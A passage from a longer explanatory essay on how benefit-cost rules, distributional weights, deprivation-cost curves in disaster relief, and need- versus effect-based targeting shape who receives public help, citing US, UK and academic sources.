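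Evidence from real programmes is mixed. Katharine Mach and colleagues, in *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (2019), studied more than 40,000 buyouts that the American government funded between 1989 and 2017. Counties that carried out buyouts tended to be richer and more densely populated than others, but within those counties the buyouts tended to be in more socially vulnerable areas. This pattern fits the calculation above, but it could also arise because richer counties have more staff to apply for grants and poorer people live in the places that flood most.

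In *Damages Done* (2019), Junia Howell and James Elliott followed American families from 1999 to 2013 and found that wealth inequality grew more in counties that received more federal disaster aid, even after allowing for the amount of damage. One plausible reason is that much of the aid goes to restoring property, which helps property owners. But the study is observational, and it doesn't isolate the effect of benefit-cost rules or flood walls.

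Some governments have adjusted their formulas. From 2011, grants for flood defences in England paid 45p for each pound of benefit to households in the most deprived fifth of areas and 20p in the least deprived three-fifths, so benefits in the most deprived areas counted 2.25 times as much. The same weighting would have narrowed the gap between X and Y, but X would still have received the larger grant, $2 million against $1.8 million.

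### Weights come and go in Washington

American agencies have used both approaches within the past three years. Circular A-4 contains the White House budget office's rules for analysing regulations. In November 2023 the office replaced the 2003 version with one that recommended distributional weights and set the exponent at 1.4. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, describes income weighting as one of the main ways the new version was meant to expand the analysis of who gains and who loses.

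The revision also gave future benefits more weight by lowering the discount rate. The 2003 version used rates of 3% and 7%. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the budget office proposed a default rate of 1.7% a year and settled on 2%. At 2%, avoiding $1 million of flood damage fifty years from now is worth about $372,000 today, compared with $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. Flood walls provide most of their benefits over decades, so this change could matter more for them than the distributional weights.

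Both changes were short-lived. President Trump revoked the executive order that had started the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), and a further order of 31 January 2025 directed the budget office to withdraw the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. On 8 April 2025 the office's director revoked the 2023 version of a companion document on federal spending, with immediate effect, and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

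The second document, Circular A-94, is less famous but matters more for infrastructure. According to *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, it has been the framework for decisions on discretionary federal grants since at least 1972, yet academics have paid it very little attention. If X and Y applied for such a grant under the reinstated rules, the main comparison would be $10 million against $4 million, and any account of the districts' incomes would be kept separate. In an application prepared in 2024, Y could have shown the larger benefit.

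### What the Green Book leaves to ministers

British rules have moved in a different direction. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that officials still relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios, which divide a project's benefits by its costs. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports concerns that the earlier guidance had favoured London and the South East. One possible reason is that property prices are higher there, so when analysts measure the benefit of new homes by the rise in land value, the same house counts for more in London than in Sunderland.

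The new edition came out in February 2026 and is 40% shorter. Analysts may use distributional weights with an exponent of 1.3, but they must present the weighted and unweighted results together. The Treasury also tells them not to reject a project because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. Even a ratio below 1 can be acceptable if the project has large benefits that cannot be valued in money.

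The same guidance limits the economist's original argument. It allows analysts to use summary measures such as the benefit-cost ratio only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. They may use the ratio to choose between two designs for a flood wall, but not to rank flood walls against roads. An optimiser that ranked every proposal in the country by its ratio would therefore break the Treasury's rules, even if its figures were accurate. Ministers have to balance the ratio against risk, the effects on different groups and places, and whatever the ratio omits.

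This makes it harder for an official to hide a value judgement inside a single number. It also constrains ministers less, because a minister can usually find something in a long table to justify a project she already wanted. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026* stresses that priced costs and benefits remain an important part of the evidence. It is too early to measure whether the change sends more money to poorer regions, which will depend on ministers' decisions.

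The Treasury is also inconsistent in its choice of exponent. It uses 1.3 to compare rich and poor people alive today, but 1.0 to compare people today with the richer people it expects in future. Its standard discount rate of 3.5% is 1.5% for impatience and the risk of catastrophe, plus the exponent times expected growth of 2% a year. With an exponent of 1.3, the rate would be 4.1%. A stronger preference for helping the poor therefore makes a flood wall's long-term benefits count for less, since the people who enjoy them will probably be better off than we are.

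For health and life, the Treasury drops the growth part of the discount rate and uses 1.5%, because it doesn't expect an extra year of life to be worth less to richer people. Avoiding £1 million of property damage in thirty years is worth £356,000 today, while a £1 million improvement in health at that time is worth £640,000. An optimiser that applied the standard rate to everything would undervalue health and life thirty years from now by almost half compared with official policy.

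### Benefits without a price

A benefit that is hard to price can drop out of the calculation even when everyone agrees that it exists. In January 2026, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on power plant turbines in which it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (airborne particles small enough to get deep into the lungs). It still estimates what its rules cost industry.

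The agency argues that its past figures misled the public. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* quotes the rule as saying they gave "a false sense of precision". The agency plans to keep quantifying emissions, and to resume putting a dollar value on their effects once it trusts its models enough. The criticism is fair for some headline figures. Under President Biden, the EPA had estimated that a limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). "Up to" and "as much as" describe the top of a range, but readers tend to remember only the number.

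But uncertainty is a reason to report a range. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, told Hirji that the agency had done so before and could do it again. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the law professor Richard Revesz also objects that benefits are easier to ignore when the costs have a dollar figure and the benefits don't. The EPA insists that it still considers people's health, and officials who read the whole analysis may do so, but an optimiser would treat the unpriced benefit as zero unless somebody added a constraint. The Treasury prices risks to life because, it says, leaving them out would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

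Outside researchers can still estimate the costs, but the agency is not required to use their figures. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the air-quality and health costs of repealing American standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, on top of the climate costs.

Officials who distrust a price can also calculate what it would have to be for a policy to break even. Suppose a clean-air rule would cost $100 million and prevent about 20 deaths a year. It breaks even if preventing a death is worth $5 million. If the rule could prevent anywhere from 8 to 40 deaths, the break-even value lies between $2.5 million and $12.5 million. Even the top of that range is below the transport department's $14.2 million, so the uncertainty, though large, doesn't affect the decision. The Treasury calls such break-even figures switching values and recommends them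 for benefits that analysts can't price.

Some people object to setting a price at all, however precise it is. Suppose a flood wall would save $3 million of property but would have to cut through an old burial ground. Many economists would say that the council can't avoid valuing the burial ground, because refusing to build would show that it's worth at least $3 million to the council. But refusing $3 million doesn't commit the council to accepting $4 million, and some residents would refuse any amount because they don't think graves are something anyone may trade.

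The council can respect that view by making the burial ground a constraint instead of giving it a price. The solver can then find the best plan that leaves the graves alone, which might avoid, say, $2.2 million of damage instead of $3 million. Residents would know that keeping the burial ground costs $800,000 in flood damage, and whose houses would flood.

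## Measuring suffering: the cost of going without in disaster relief

An earthquake or flood often destroys shops, so survivors may be unable to buy water at any price. Aid agencies have to ration whatever reaches the nearest airport or warehouse. Software can help them plan where each truck goes, and researchers have argued for more than a decade about what it should minimise.

Many relief models are adapted from commercial freight models, which minimise the cost of filling every order. *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models* (Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues, 2013) argues that relief models should instead minimise social cost. This is the cost of transport and handling plus the deprivation cost, a money value put on the suffering of people who lack a good or service.

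*Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics* (Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras, 2016) summarises the case against the alternatives. A model that minimises transport cost would send no trucks unless a rule required it to meet every demand, and after a disaster there aren't enough supplies to do that. Analysts can instead set a minimum level of service, but if supplies are too short to meet it, they have to keep lowering it until the solver finds a plan. They can also add a penalty for each missed delivery, but if the penalty is low, the model will skip villages that are expensive to reach.

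Minimising unmet demand, though it seems closer to the purpose of relief, treats two places that lack the same amount of water as equally urgent, even if one has been waiting much longer. It also treats shortages as a backlog that can be filled later, but someone who has gone three days without food can't eat three days' meals when the truck arrives.

### Two villages, one truck

Suppose one truck of water can reach either village A, where 1,000 people have been without water for one day, or village B, where 200 people have been without it for four. The other village must wait another day. If each person's suffering grows with the square of the days without water, another day's wait would raise it from 1 unit to 4 for someone in A, an increase of 3, and from 16 to 25 for someone in B, an increase of 9. Multiplying these increases by the number of people in each village gives the second row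 of the table.

| Suffering grows with | Added by another day in A | Added by another day in B | Truck goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of days | 1,000 | 200 | A |
| the square of the days | 3,000 | 1,800 | A |
| the cube of the days | 7,000 | 12,200 | B |

The first row gives the same answer as minimising unmet demand. The decision switches at a power just under 2.5. People who agree on how many people live in each village and how long they have waited can still disagree about where to send the truck.

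There are good reasons to think that the curve gets steeper. A few hours without water make people thirsty, a day or two makes them weak and confused, and after several days their organs fail. Households also run out of stored water and start drinking from unsafe sources. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras use an exponential curve for urgent supplies, in which the cost in dollars to a person who has waited h hours is

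cost = e^(1.5 + 0.12h) − e^1.5

This comes to about $75 after one day, $1,400 after two and $25,000 after three. On this curve, another day adds over a thousand times as much suffering in B as in A.

### Asking what a wait is worth

Researchers estimate these curves using contingent valuation surveys, in which an interviewer describes a situation, such as a day without water, and asks how much the person would pay for a supply. Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues used this method for drinking water in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions* and found that the cost did not rise linearly with time.

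In a discrete choice survey, people choose between options instead of naming a price. Suppose half of them would rather pay $30 for a box of supplies now than get it free tomorrow. A typical person then values avoiding a day's wait at about $30. If they split evenly at $120 for a two-day wait, the second day adds $90, three times the cost of the first, which fits a cost that grows with the square of the waiting time. *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations* (Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of this type in parts of Colombia that had experienced floods and earthquakes. There too, the cost rose faster as the wait got longer.

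The surveys support a curve that steepens, but they disagree on how high it should be. *A Novel Approach to Include Social Costs in Humanitarian Objective Functions* (Diehlmann, Hiemsch and colleagues, 2020) reports that published curves for the same good can differ by a factor of three or more. It shows why this matters with the example of a plane carrying water for two cities, of 600 and 200 people. If the plane lands in the larger city, the smaller one waits 4.5 hours and trucking costs €560. If it lands in the smaller city, a better road cuts the larger city's wait to 2.5 hours and the trucking cost to €280.

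With one published curve, deprivation costs €1,114 in the first case and €1,377 in the second, so landing in the smaller city is cheaper overall, at €1,657 compared with €1,674. Tripling the curve reverses the decision, but so would raising it by only 7%, and no survey of disaster victims is that precise.

### What the curve does to a relief plan

Most of the evidence on using deprivation cost comes from simulations. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras modelled five settlements of 100 people over ten days, with enough urgent supplies to meet a quarter of the need. When trucks had to carry full loads, the best plan left everyone waiting about 26 hours at a time, at a deprivation cost of $304,668. Allowing smaller, more frequent loads cut the waits to between five and eight hours and the deprivation cost to $73,376.

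Both plans delivered the same total amount of supplies and left people without them for an average of 180 hours out of 240. The cost fell by three quarters because the model resets a person's suffering to zero at each delivery, even when the delivery lasts an hour. That is a fair approximation for drinking water, but a tent that someone can use for only one hour in six provides little shelter. The researchers acknowledge that deprivation can do permanent damage, which their model leaves out to keep the calculation manageable.

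van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes (2023), in *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs*, tested newer methods on data from the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Their software simulates a week of relief thousands of times and learns value functions, which estimate the future cost of leaving each district with a given stock and wait. A solver then weighs that estimate against the immediate costs. The researchers compared this with a solver that makes a fresh plan every six hours, and with a simple rule that sends everything to the district with the highest deprivation cost.

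| Method in the Nepal simulation | Deprivation cost | Transport cost | Longest wait | Demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, simple rule | 73,328 | 19,095 | 84 hours | 98% |
| Trucks, fresh plan every six hours | 10,744 | 26,427 | 32 hours | 86% |
| Trucks and drones, fresh plan every six hours | 9,439 | 23,691 | 25 hours | 89% |
| Trucks and drones, learned linear functions | 8,816 | 21,648 | 26 hours | 91% |
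| Trucks and drones, learned neural network | 10,767 | 20,570 | 32 hours | 90% |

The simple rule met the most demand of any method in the table but caused almost seven times as much deprivation as replanning with the same trucks. This supports the criticism that unmet demand is a poor measure of suffering. Drones helped because they could carry small loads to remote districts. With the learned linear functions, they cut both deprivation and transport costs by 18% compared with the best plan for trucks alone.

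The neural network had a lower total social cost than replanning with drones because it saved on transport, but deprivation was 14% higher and the longest wait was seven hours longer. An agency that looked only at social cost would call this an improvement. The study used deprivation cost as the objective throughout, so it can't show how much better or worse survivors would do under a different objective.

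Researchers disagree about whether the curve makes relief fairer. *An effective two-stage stochastic multi-trip location-transportation model with social concerns* (Moreno, Alem and colleagues, 2018) used data from the 2011 floods and landslides near Rio de Janeiro and found that minimising deprivation cost spread aid more evenly between areas. But *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics* (Gutjahr and Fischer, 2018) proved that, with a fixed budget, minimising deprivation cost can produce "arbitrarily unfair solutions". Both can be right, because a steep curve discourages very long waits, but a village that is expensive enough to reach may still have to wait much longer than the rest.

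Gutjahr and Fischer add a term based on the Gini index, which is zero when everyone is equally deprived and rises with inequality. In their Nepal example, accepting a slightly higher average deprivation cost greatly reduced inequality. The Gini index wouldn't work as the only objective, because a plan that left everyone equally thirsty would get a perfect score. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) also treats inequality as one of two objectives, but measures it in unmet demand.

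Deprivation cost can also be so large that transport cost hardly matters. Diehlmann and colleagues imagined that Berlin's tap water had failed and that the city had to distribute bottled water through up to twelve warehouses. Using all twelve instead of four would cost about €0.7 million more but reduce deprivation cost by €20 million, to €455 million. If the city were 10% short of water, deprivation cost would more than double.

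They propose rescaling the two costs and letting officials choose how much weight each gets, because an agency may have other good uses for its money. But an official who refuses to spend €0.7 million to avoid €20 million of suffering is in effect judging the survey price to be more than 25 times too high. She may be right, but she should state that judgement openly.

### Should severe suffering come first?

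Holguín-Veras and colleagues make a utilitarian argument, since they want relief to do the greatest good for the greatest number. Some philosophers believe that we have a stronger duty to address severe suffering than ordinary losses. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering and happiness are not symmetrical, and that one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain. He wanted public policy to minimise avoidable suffering, and to share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a food shortage, as equally as possible. Jamie Mayerfeld, in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), and Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), also argue for giving priority to suffering.

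Few people would object to letting a warehouse flood to get water to people dying of thirst. Putting the worst suffering first is more controversial when the ordinary losses are large. If a region loses its harvest because trucks carried water instead of seed, many families will be poorer for years, though perhaps none will suffer as badly as the people who got the water would have without it.

As with the exponent in distributional weights, planners can reach the same formula for different reasons. One may think suffering grows with the cube of the days without water, while another thinks it grows with the square but gives extra weight to people who are suffering badly. A survey or a medical study might change the first planner's mind, but not the second's.

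Health researchers have tried to measure severe suffering without converting it into money. In 2017 a *Lancet* commission on palliative care introduced a measure called serious health-related suffering. Suffering is health-related if it comes with illness or injury. It is serious if it can't be relieved without medical help and interferes with a person's physical, social, spiritual or emotional functioning. The commission estimated that 61 million people experienced such suffering in 2015, including 25.5 million who died that year.

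Pain relief for dying patients scores poorly on measures that mainly count added years of life, so counting this suffering makes a neglected need visible. After an earthquake, it could justify putting morphine for people with crushed limbs on the first flight. But the measure works like a threshold, so a headcount gives unbearable pain the same weight as pain that only just qualifies. Somebody would still have to decide how much worse the unbearable pain is before allocating the morphine.

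### Poor people's answers

As with flood damage, willingness to pay for water depends partly on how much money people have. If an agency estimated a separate curve for each district, poorer districts would have lower curves and get less water. The surveys may also underestimate how steep the curve is, because people's suffering keeps increasing after they have offered all the money they have.

Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras use the same curve for everybody, reasoning that aid workers rarely have detailed information about individuals after a disaster. This stops the model from favouring rich villages over poor ones. Halving the curve everywhere wouldn't change the choice between villages A and B.

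But it could change whether a truck leaves at all. In one simulation of less urgent supplies, an extra trip to the farthest settlement would have cost $500 and reduced deprivation cost by $426. The model didn't send the truck, although 18% of the stock was still in the warehouse at the end. If the people in the survey had been richer and offered 20% more, the reduction would have been $511 and the model would have sent the truck.

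Distributional weights could correct for some of this. Diehlmann and colleagues also mention a scale that rates deprivation from 0 to 10 instead of pricing it. Such a scale avoids the problem of poverty when an agency is choosing between villages, but the agency can't use it to work out how much fuel a point of suffering is worth.

### When death improves the figures

Suppose nobody survives more than five days without water. If the truck goes to village A, the 200 people in village B will die tomorrow. After that they can't suffer, so a model that counts only the suffering of the living will score their deaths as an improvement. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised the same problem for Popper in 1958, pointing out that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering should kill everyone painlessly.

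Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras say that their cost curve already penalises such deaths. The model makes no deliveries to a settlement after the survival limit, but it charges for outstanding deprivation at the end of the plan, so the penalty depends on the plan's length. Without a cap on the exponential curve above, a person whom no truck ever reaches costs about $8 million in a five-day plan and $14 trillion in a ten-day one. An analyst who removes the dead from the population figures would also remove the charge.

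A better solution is to count deaths separately. In the village example with the square curve, B comes first if each death counts for more than 6 units, which is only twice the figure for each person in A going another day without water. Hardly anyone would value a life that low, so people who disagree about the curve can still agree to save B. The agency doesn't need a precise price for a death, so it can avoid using the Treasury's values, which the Treasury warns against applying to rescues.

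### A million short waits

A steep curve gives long waits much more weight, but enough short waits can still outweigh them. On the exponential curve, a two-hour wait costs about $1.20 per person, or $1.2 million for a city of a million people. That equals the total cost for 48 people who go without water for three days. A model that minimises the total would therefore leave 47 people without water for three days, and perhaps let them die, to spare everyone in the city a two-hour wait. Minimising total hardship favoured the care homes in the generator example, but it would not have done so if enough people elsewhere had faced a few cold minutes.

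T. M. Scanlon discusses a similar case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician at a television station is trapped and getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's.

Alastair Norcross replies to arguments of this kind in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He accepts that enough headaches could outweigh a life, and points out that we already allow higher speed limits than we would if we cared only about preventing deaths. One difference is that a speed limit exposes nearly everybody to a small risk in return for a benefit they share, while the relief planner would abandon 47 particular people who get nothing from the city's shorter wait.

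In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in which smaller claims are added up only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Software could approximate this with a constraint that aid must first reach everyone who would otherwise go more than two days without water, and then minimise total deprivation for the rest.

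This constraint protects the 47 people, but it treats a 49-hour wait very differently from a 47-hour one. It could also send the whole fleet after one person on a mountain while thousands of others approach the limit. The agency would need a second rule about how much it may devote to one rescue, which brings back some of the weighing the constraint was meant to avoid.

### Delay is easier to see than suffering

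Deprivation cost is usually a function of how long people go without supplies and how many people are affected. In van Steenbergen and colleagues' model, aid workers report each district's stock and demand, and the software calculates suffering from those figures. Two people who have gone a day without a water delivery get the same score, even if one is a newborn and the other has a well.

Direct evidence about suffering is harder to get. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) selected 113 papers for *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* and say that researchers still understand poorly how losing these services harms people, partly because the harm is hard to measure. One approach is to record what people can no longer do. After Typhoon Faxai hit Japan in 2019, power and water took about two weeks to return fully in Chiba Prefecture. During that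 time, more than half of the affected households couldn't manage daily activities such as cooking and washing. Researchers could compare reports like this from places that waited different lengths of time to check whether a curve has roughly the right shape.

Agencies would find it harder to use such reports to direct trucks during the emergency. If a village gets water sooner by describing its situation as desperate, every village has a reason to do so. Waiting times are harder to exaggerate, so an agency could rank places mainly by how long they have waited and ask health workers to identify exceptions, such as a maternity ward, where a few hours without clean water may be as dangerous as several days elsewhere.

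## Should help go to the worst off or to those who gain most?

People who agree on how to measure welfare can still disagree about whom to help. Suppose a council has two identical grants and three poor households. Everyone accepts the council's welfare scale, on which the households score 20, 35 and 50, and the forecast that a grant would raise those scores by 2, 8 and 10 respectively. The poorest household would gain least, perhaps because a moneylender would take most of the grant.

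| Who gets the grants | Final scores | Total gain | Lowest final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two poorest (20 and 35) | 22, 43, 50 | 10 | 22 |
| The two that gain most (35 and 50) | 20, 43, 60 | 18 | 20 |
| The poorest and the least poor (20 and 50) | 22, 35, 60 | 12 | 22 |

The top row is need-based targeting, which gives help first to those who are, or probably will be, worst off without it. The middle row is effect-based targeting, which gives help first to those who will probably benefit most from it.

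A utilitarian adds up everybody's welfare and chooses the largest total. Because the grants cost the same, this leads to effect-based targeting. Someone who follows maximin, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off household and would rather it had 22 than 20, even if the household at 50 stood to gain 1,000. A prioritarian thinks a gain matters more the worse off the person is, but that a large enough gain to somebody better off can outweigh it.

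The household at 35 gets a grant under both methods of targeting, so the argument is about the other grant, which can raise the poorest household by 2 or the least poor by 10. A prioritarian will give it to the poorest only if each point there counts for more than five times as much. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, describe a formula from the economist Anthony Atkinson that can supply such weights. Each household's level z counts as

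φ(z) = z^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

and the planner maximises the sum. (At ε = 1, the logarithm of z takes its place.) When ε is zero this is the utilitarian rule, and as ε grows it approaches maximin. At ε = 1.5, raising the poorest household adds 0.021 and raising the least poor adds 0.025, so the grant goes to the least poor. At ε = 2, the figures are 0.0045 and 0.0033, and it goes to the poorest. The switch comes at about 1.7. The formula resembles the income weights used for flood walls, but these scores already measure welfare, so here ε can only express how much priority the worse off should get.

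The allocation in the bottom row of the table leaves the lowest score at 22, just as need-based targeting does, but produces a larger total. Because need-based targeting ignores gains, it rules this allocation out, even though a council that cared first about the poorest household and then about the total would choose it.

### Need is easier to predict than benefit

Agencies often target by need because need is easier to predict than benefit. To predict who will be out of work in a year, an employment office needs only records of people who got no coaching. To predict who will benefit from coaching, it has to compare what happens to each person with and without it, but only one of those happens. A randomised trial addresses this by comparing averages across groups. But a trial with 1,000 job seekers may include only 20 former miners over fifty, and comparing ten who got coaching with ten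 who didn't reveals very little about how coaching affects that group.

The best-known test of the two approaches comes from Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave eligible rural households a single payment of about $1,000. According to a summary of the project, *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, the randomised programme covered 653 villages, and the researchers had survey data from almost 5,000 households. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to study effects on consumption, food security, income and assets. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017), in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, had specified the outcomes and tests in a plan, which makes it harder to pick the comparison that turns out best.

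In the 2022 version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues reported that targeting on deprivation alone was generally unattractive "even when the social planner's preferences are highly redistributive". Their published version (2025) is more cautious, describing such targeting as unattractive unless those preferences are "extremely redistributive". Someone who follows maximin has extremely redistributive preferences, so the study gives that person no reason to stop targeting on deprivation. The researchers also warned in 2022 that a planner with simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion. The households had already met the charity's eligibility rules, so the choice was probably between poor people and very poor people. Favouring need might look better in a programme open to everyone.

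Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, summarise the Kenyan result by saying that those most affected "are not always the poorest". Their own work on PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, shows that the answer also depends on which effect one has in mind. They suggest that somebody who cared only about schooling should give priority to richer households, while somebody who cared only about health should give it to indigenous ones. (They also point out that a programme's preference for the poor may reflect either a higher weight on poor people or larger effects on them.)

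### Five trials

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two approaches on five randomised trials from very different fields. For each trial, they trained one model to predict how people would fare without help and another to predict how much the help would change that. They then used people left out of the training data to estimate how much good would come from ranking people by each prediction.

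People in greater need tended to benefit more in most of the trials, though in the job-training trial need made almost no difference. This gives need-based targeting some support, but the margins of error were wide, and it did not clearly beat choosing people at random in any trial. Effect-based targeting also had mixed results, beating need-based targeting by a statistically significant margin only in the class-size trial, which was the largest. The acupuncture trial suggests one reason, since the data on each patient, which included age, sex, years of headaches and whether they were migraines, may be of little use in predicting who responds to acupuncture.

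The researchers then simulated a much better model by ranking people with estimates that drew on their actual outcomes. No agency could do this, because it would have to know the results before it gave any help. With these estimates, effect-based targeting won clearly in all five trials, but the simulation probably overstates the size of the win. If a trainee finds a good job by luck, that luck raises his rank and also makes the ranking look more successful.

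Sharma and Wilder also asked how strongly a planner would have to favour needy people before need-based targeting did better. They compared the weight on someone at the 75th percentile of need with the weight on someone at the 25th. Because agencies seldom have clean trial data, Sharma and Wilder deliberately biased the effect estimates by selectively removing cases, including treated people who had seemed to gain most. The table gives the ratios of these weights, calculated from their results, when the share removed was 10%.

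| Trial | People | Ratio needed, ordinary estimates | Ratio needed, idealised estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grants to very poor households in India | 796 | 1 | 70 |
| Job training in the United States | 722 | none found | 26 |
| Liquorice gargle for sore throats after surgery | 236 | 1 | 55 |
| Acupuncture for headaches | 401 | 4.5 | 43 |
| Smaller school classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | 4.5 | none found |

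A ratio of 1 means that need-based targeting did at least as well without any extra weight on need, and "none found" means that no ratio up to about 100 was enough. With ordinary estimates, even a strict utilitarian had no reason to prefer effect-based targeting for the Indian grants or the gargle. With idealised estimates, a planner would have to give a needy person's gain at least 26 times the weight to prefer need-based targeting, compared with five times in the three-household example. The idealised ratios fell as the bias got worse, and the ratio for the Indian grants reached 1 once the researchers removed 40%.

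Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle to effect-based targeting is a shortage of data rich enough to predict who benefits, rather than bias or a concern for inequality. The idealised results support this, but they can't show that such data exist, and some effects may depend on things nobody could record in advance.

Homelessness services offer several kinds of help, which complicates the choice further. Kube, Das and Fowler (2019), in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, used records from a large city to predict how likely each household was to become homeless again after each kind. They then reassigned households without adding places. The predicted number returning to homelessness fell substantially, but a significant fraction of households had a higher predicted risk than under the original allocation. A utilitarian would accept that if the total fell far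 enough. Somebody who thinks a family's needs should decide what help it gets might not, particularly if the families who lost out were the most vulnerable. The evidence is weaker than a trial's, because caseworkers may have chosen a service for reasons that don't appear in the records.

### Learning while helping

An agency that always helps the neediest people has trouble measuring the effect of its help, because it has no similar group of unhelped people for comparison. Choosing recipients by lottery would solve this, but it would turn away some people in desperate need while helping others who might manage alone. Wilder and Welle (2025), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise in which everyone has some chance of getting help and people in greater need have a higher chance.

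Let p be a person's probability of getting help. In the simplest version of the method, software chooses these probabilities to minimise the average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

which measures how uncertain the estimate of the programme's average effect will be. The agency sets two limits: how many places it has, and how well the places must reach people in need. For someone with an even chance the expression equals 4. It rises to 6.25 at a probability of 80% and to 101 at 99%. Good odds for the neediest therefore cost little precision, while near-certainty costs a great deal. So the software tends to give them a high probability without guaranteeing them a place, and it gives people just below the usual cut-off a real chance.

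Wilder and Welle tested this compromise on two datasets from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In one, covering 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance, need meant the predicted risk of at least four emergency department visits in the next year. In the other, covering 76,052 people leaving jail, it meant the predicted risk of going back within a year. The compromise achieved 90% of the best possible targeting with about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial needs to detect the effect. For example, if strict need-based targeting would reach 200 people who were heading for a bad outcome, the compromise would reach 180.

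The county could instead keep its strict ranking and compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. This comparison would need 4 to 10 times as many people as a trial, and it would show only how the help affects people near the cut-off.

The people and their predicted risks were real, but the researchers simulated the effect of the help, assuming in the main analysis that it prevented a tenth of bad outcomes. The test therefore estimates what the county would give up to find out whether a programme works, but doesn't show whether any of its programmes do. The method is designed mainly to estimate an average effect. The county could use that average to decide whether to expand a programme or close it, but ranking people by benefit requires separate estimates for different kinds of people, and so more data. In the example, the 20 people would miss out on help so that the county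 could gain knowledge that mostly helps later applicants.

### Strict ranking or proportional shares

A council that has decided to favour people in need still has to choose a procedure. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two. Under strict ranking, everybody in the top tier gets a place before anybody in the next. Under proportional weights, each tier gets a fixed share of the places. In both cases, if a tier has more people than places, all its members have the same chance of getting one.

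In an invented case, 500 people from the north of a city and 500 from the south apply for housing.

| Tier | North | South | Share of places under weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Moderate need | 210 | 190 | 30% |
| Least need | 200 | 300 | 20% |

With 500 places, the council houses everybody in the top two tiers under strict ranking. This covers 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners, so a northerner is 1.5 times as likely to get a home. If the council cuts the number of places to 100, it houses 18% of northerners and 2% of southerners. A northerner is then nine times as likely to get a home, but the gap in percentage points has narrowed from 20 to 16. The council could truthfully report that the gap had shrunk, even though southerners' chances had fallen sharply relative to northerners'.

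Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking this relative gap can grow without limit as resources shrink. That happens only if one group's chance falls towards zero faster than the other's. In the example, the ratio stays at nine whether there are 50 places or 10, because all the places go to the top tier, whose mix of northerners and southerners doesn't change. If that tier had 99 northerners and one southerner, the ratio would be 99. When an algorithm gives every person a separate rank, each tier has one member, and a group with nobody near the top can get no places.

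Under the proportional weights, 100 places would split 50, 30 and 20 between the tiers. Northerners would get about 69 and southerners about 31. A northerner would be 2.2 times as likely to get a home, however few places there were. But half of the people in greatest need would go without while 20 people in the lowest tier got homes. Moon and Guha's basic version also wastes places when there are plenty. With 500 places, 250 would be set aside for the 100 people in the top tier, and the extra 150 would stand empty unless the council added a rule for passing them on.

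Moon and Guha also use October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city to model a scheme that puts families before single adults. Refugees there were more likely than others to be in families. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, ranking families strictly first would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others, which the researchers describe as a 26% higher chance for refugees. Giving families 70% of the weight and single adults 30% would reduce that advantage to 13%. The difference under strict ranking is about one person in a hundred, but an applicant who sees refugees housed more often may well care more about the ratio.

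Neither measure can show whether the gap is unfair. If northerners need housing more urgently, a ratio of nine is what need-based targeting should produce. But if the questionnaire misses kinds of need that are common in the south, southerners have a good complaint even at a ratio of 1.5.

### Rules for an emergency

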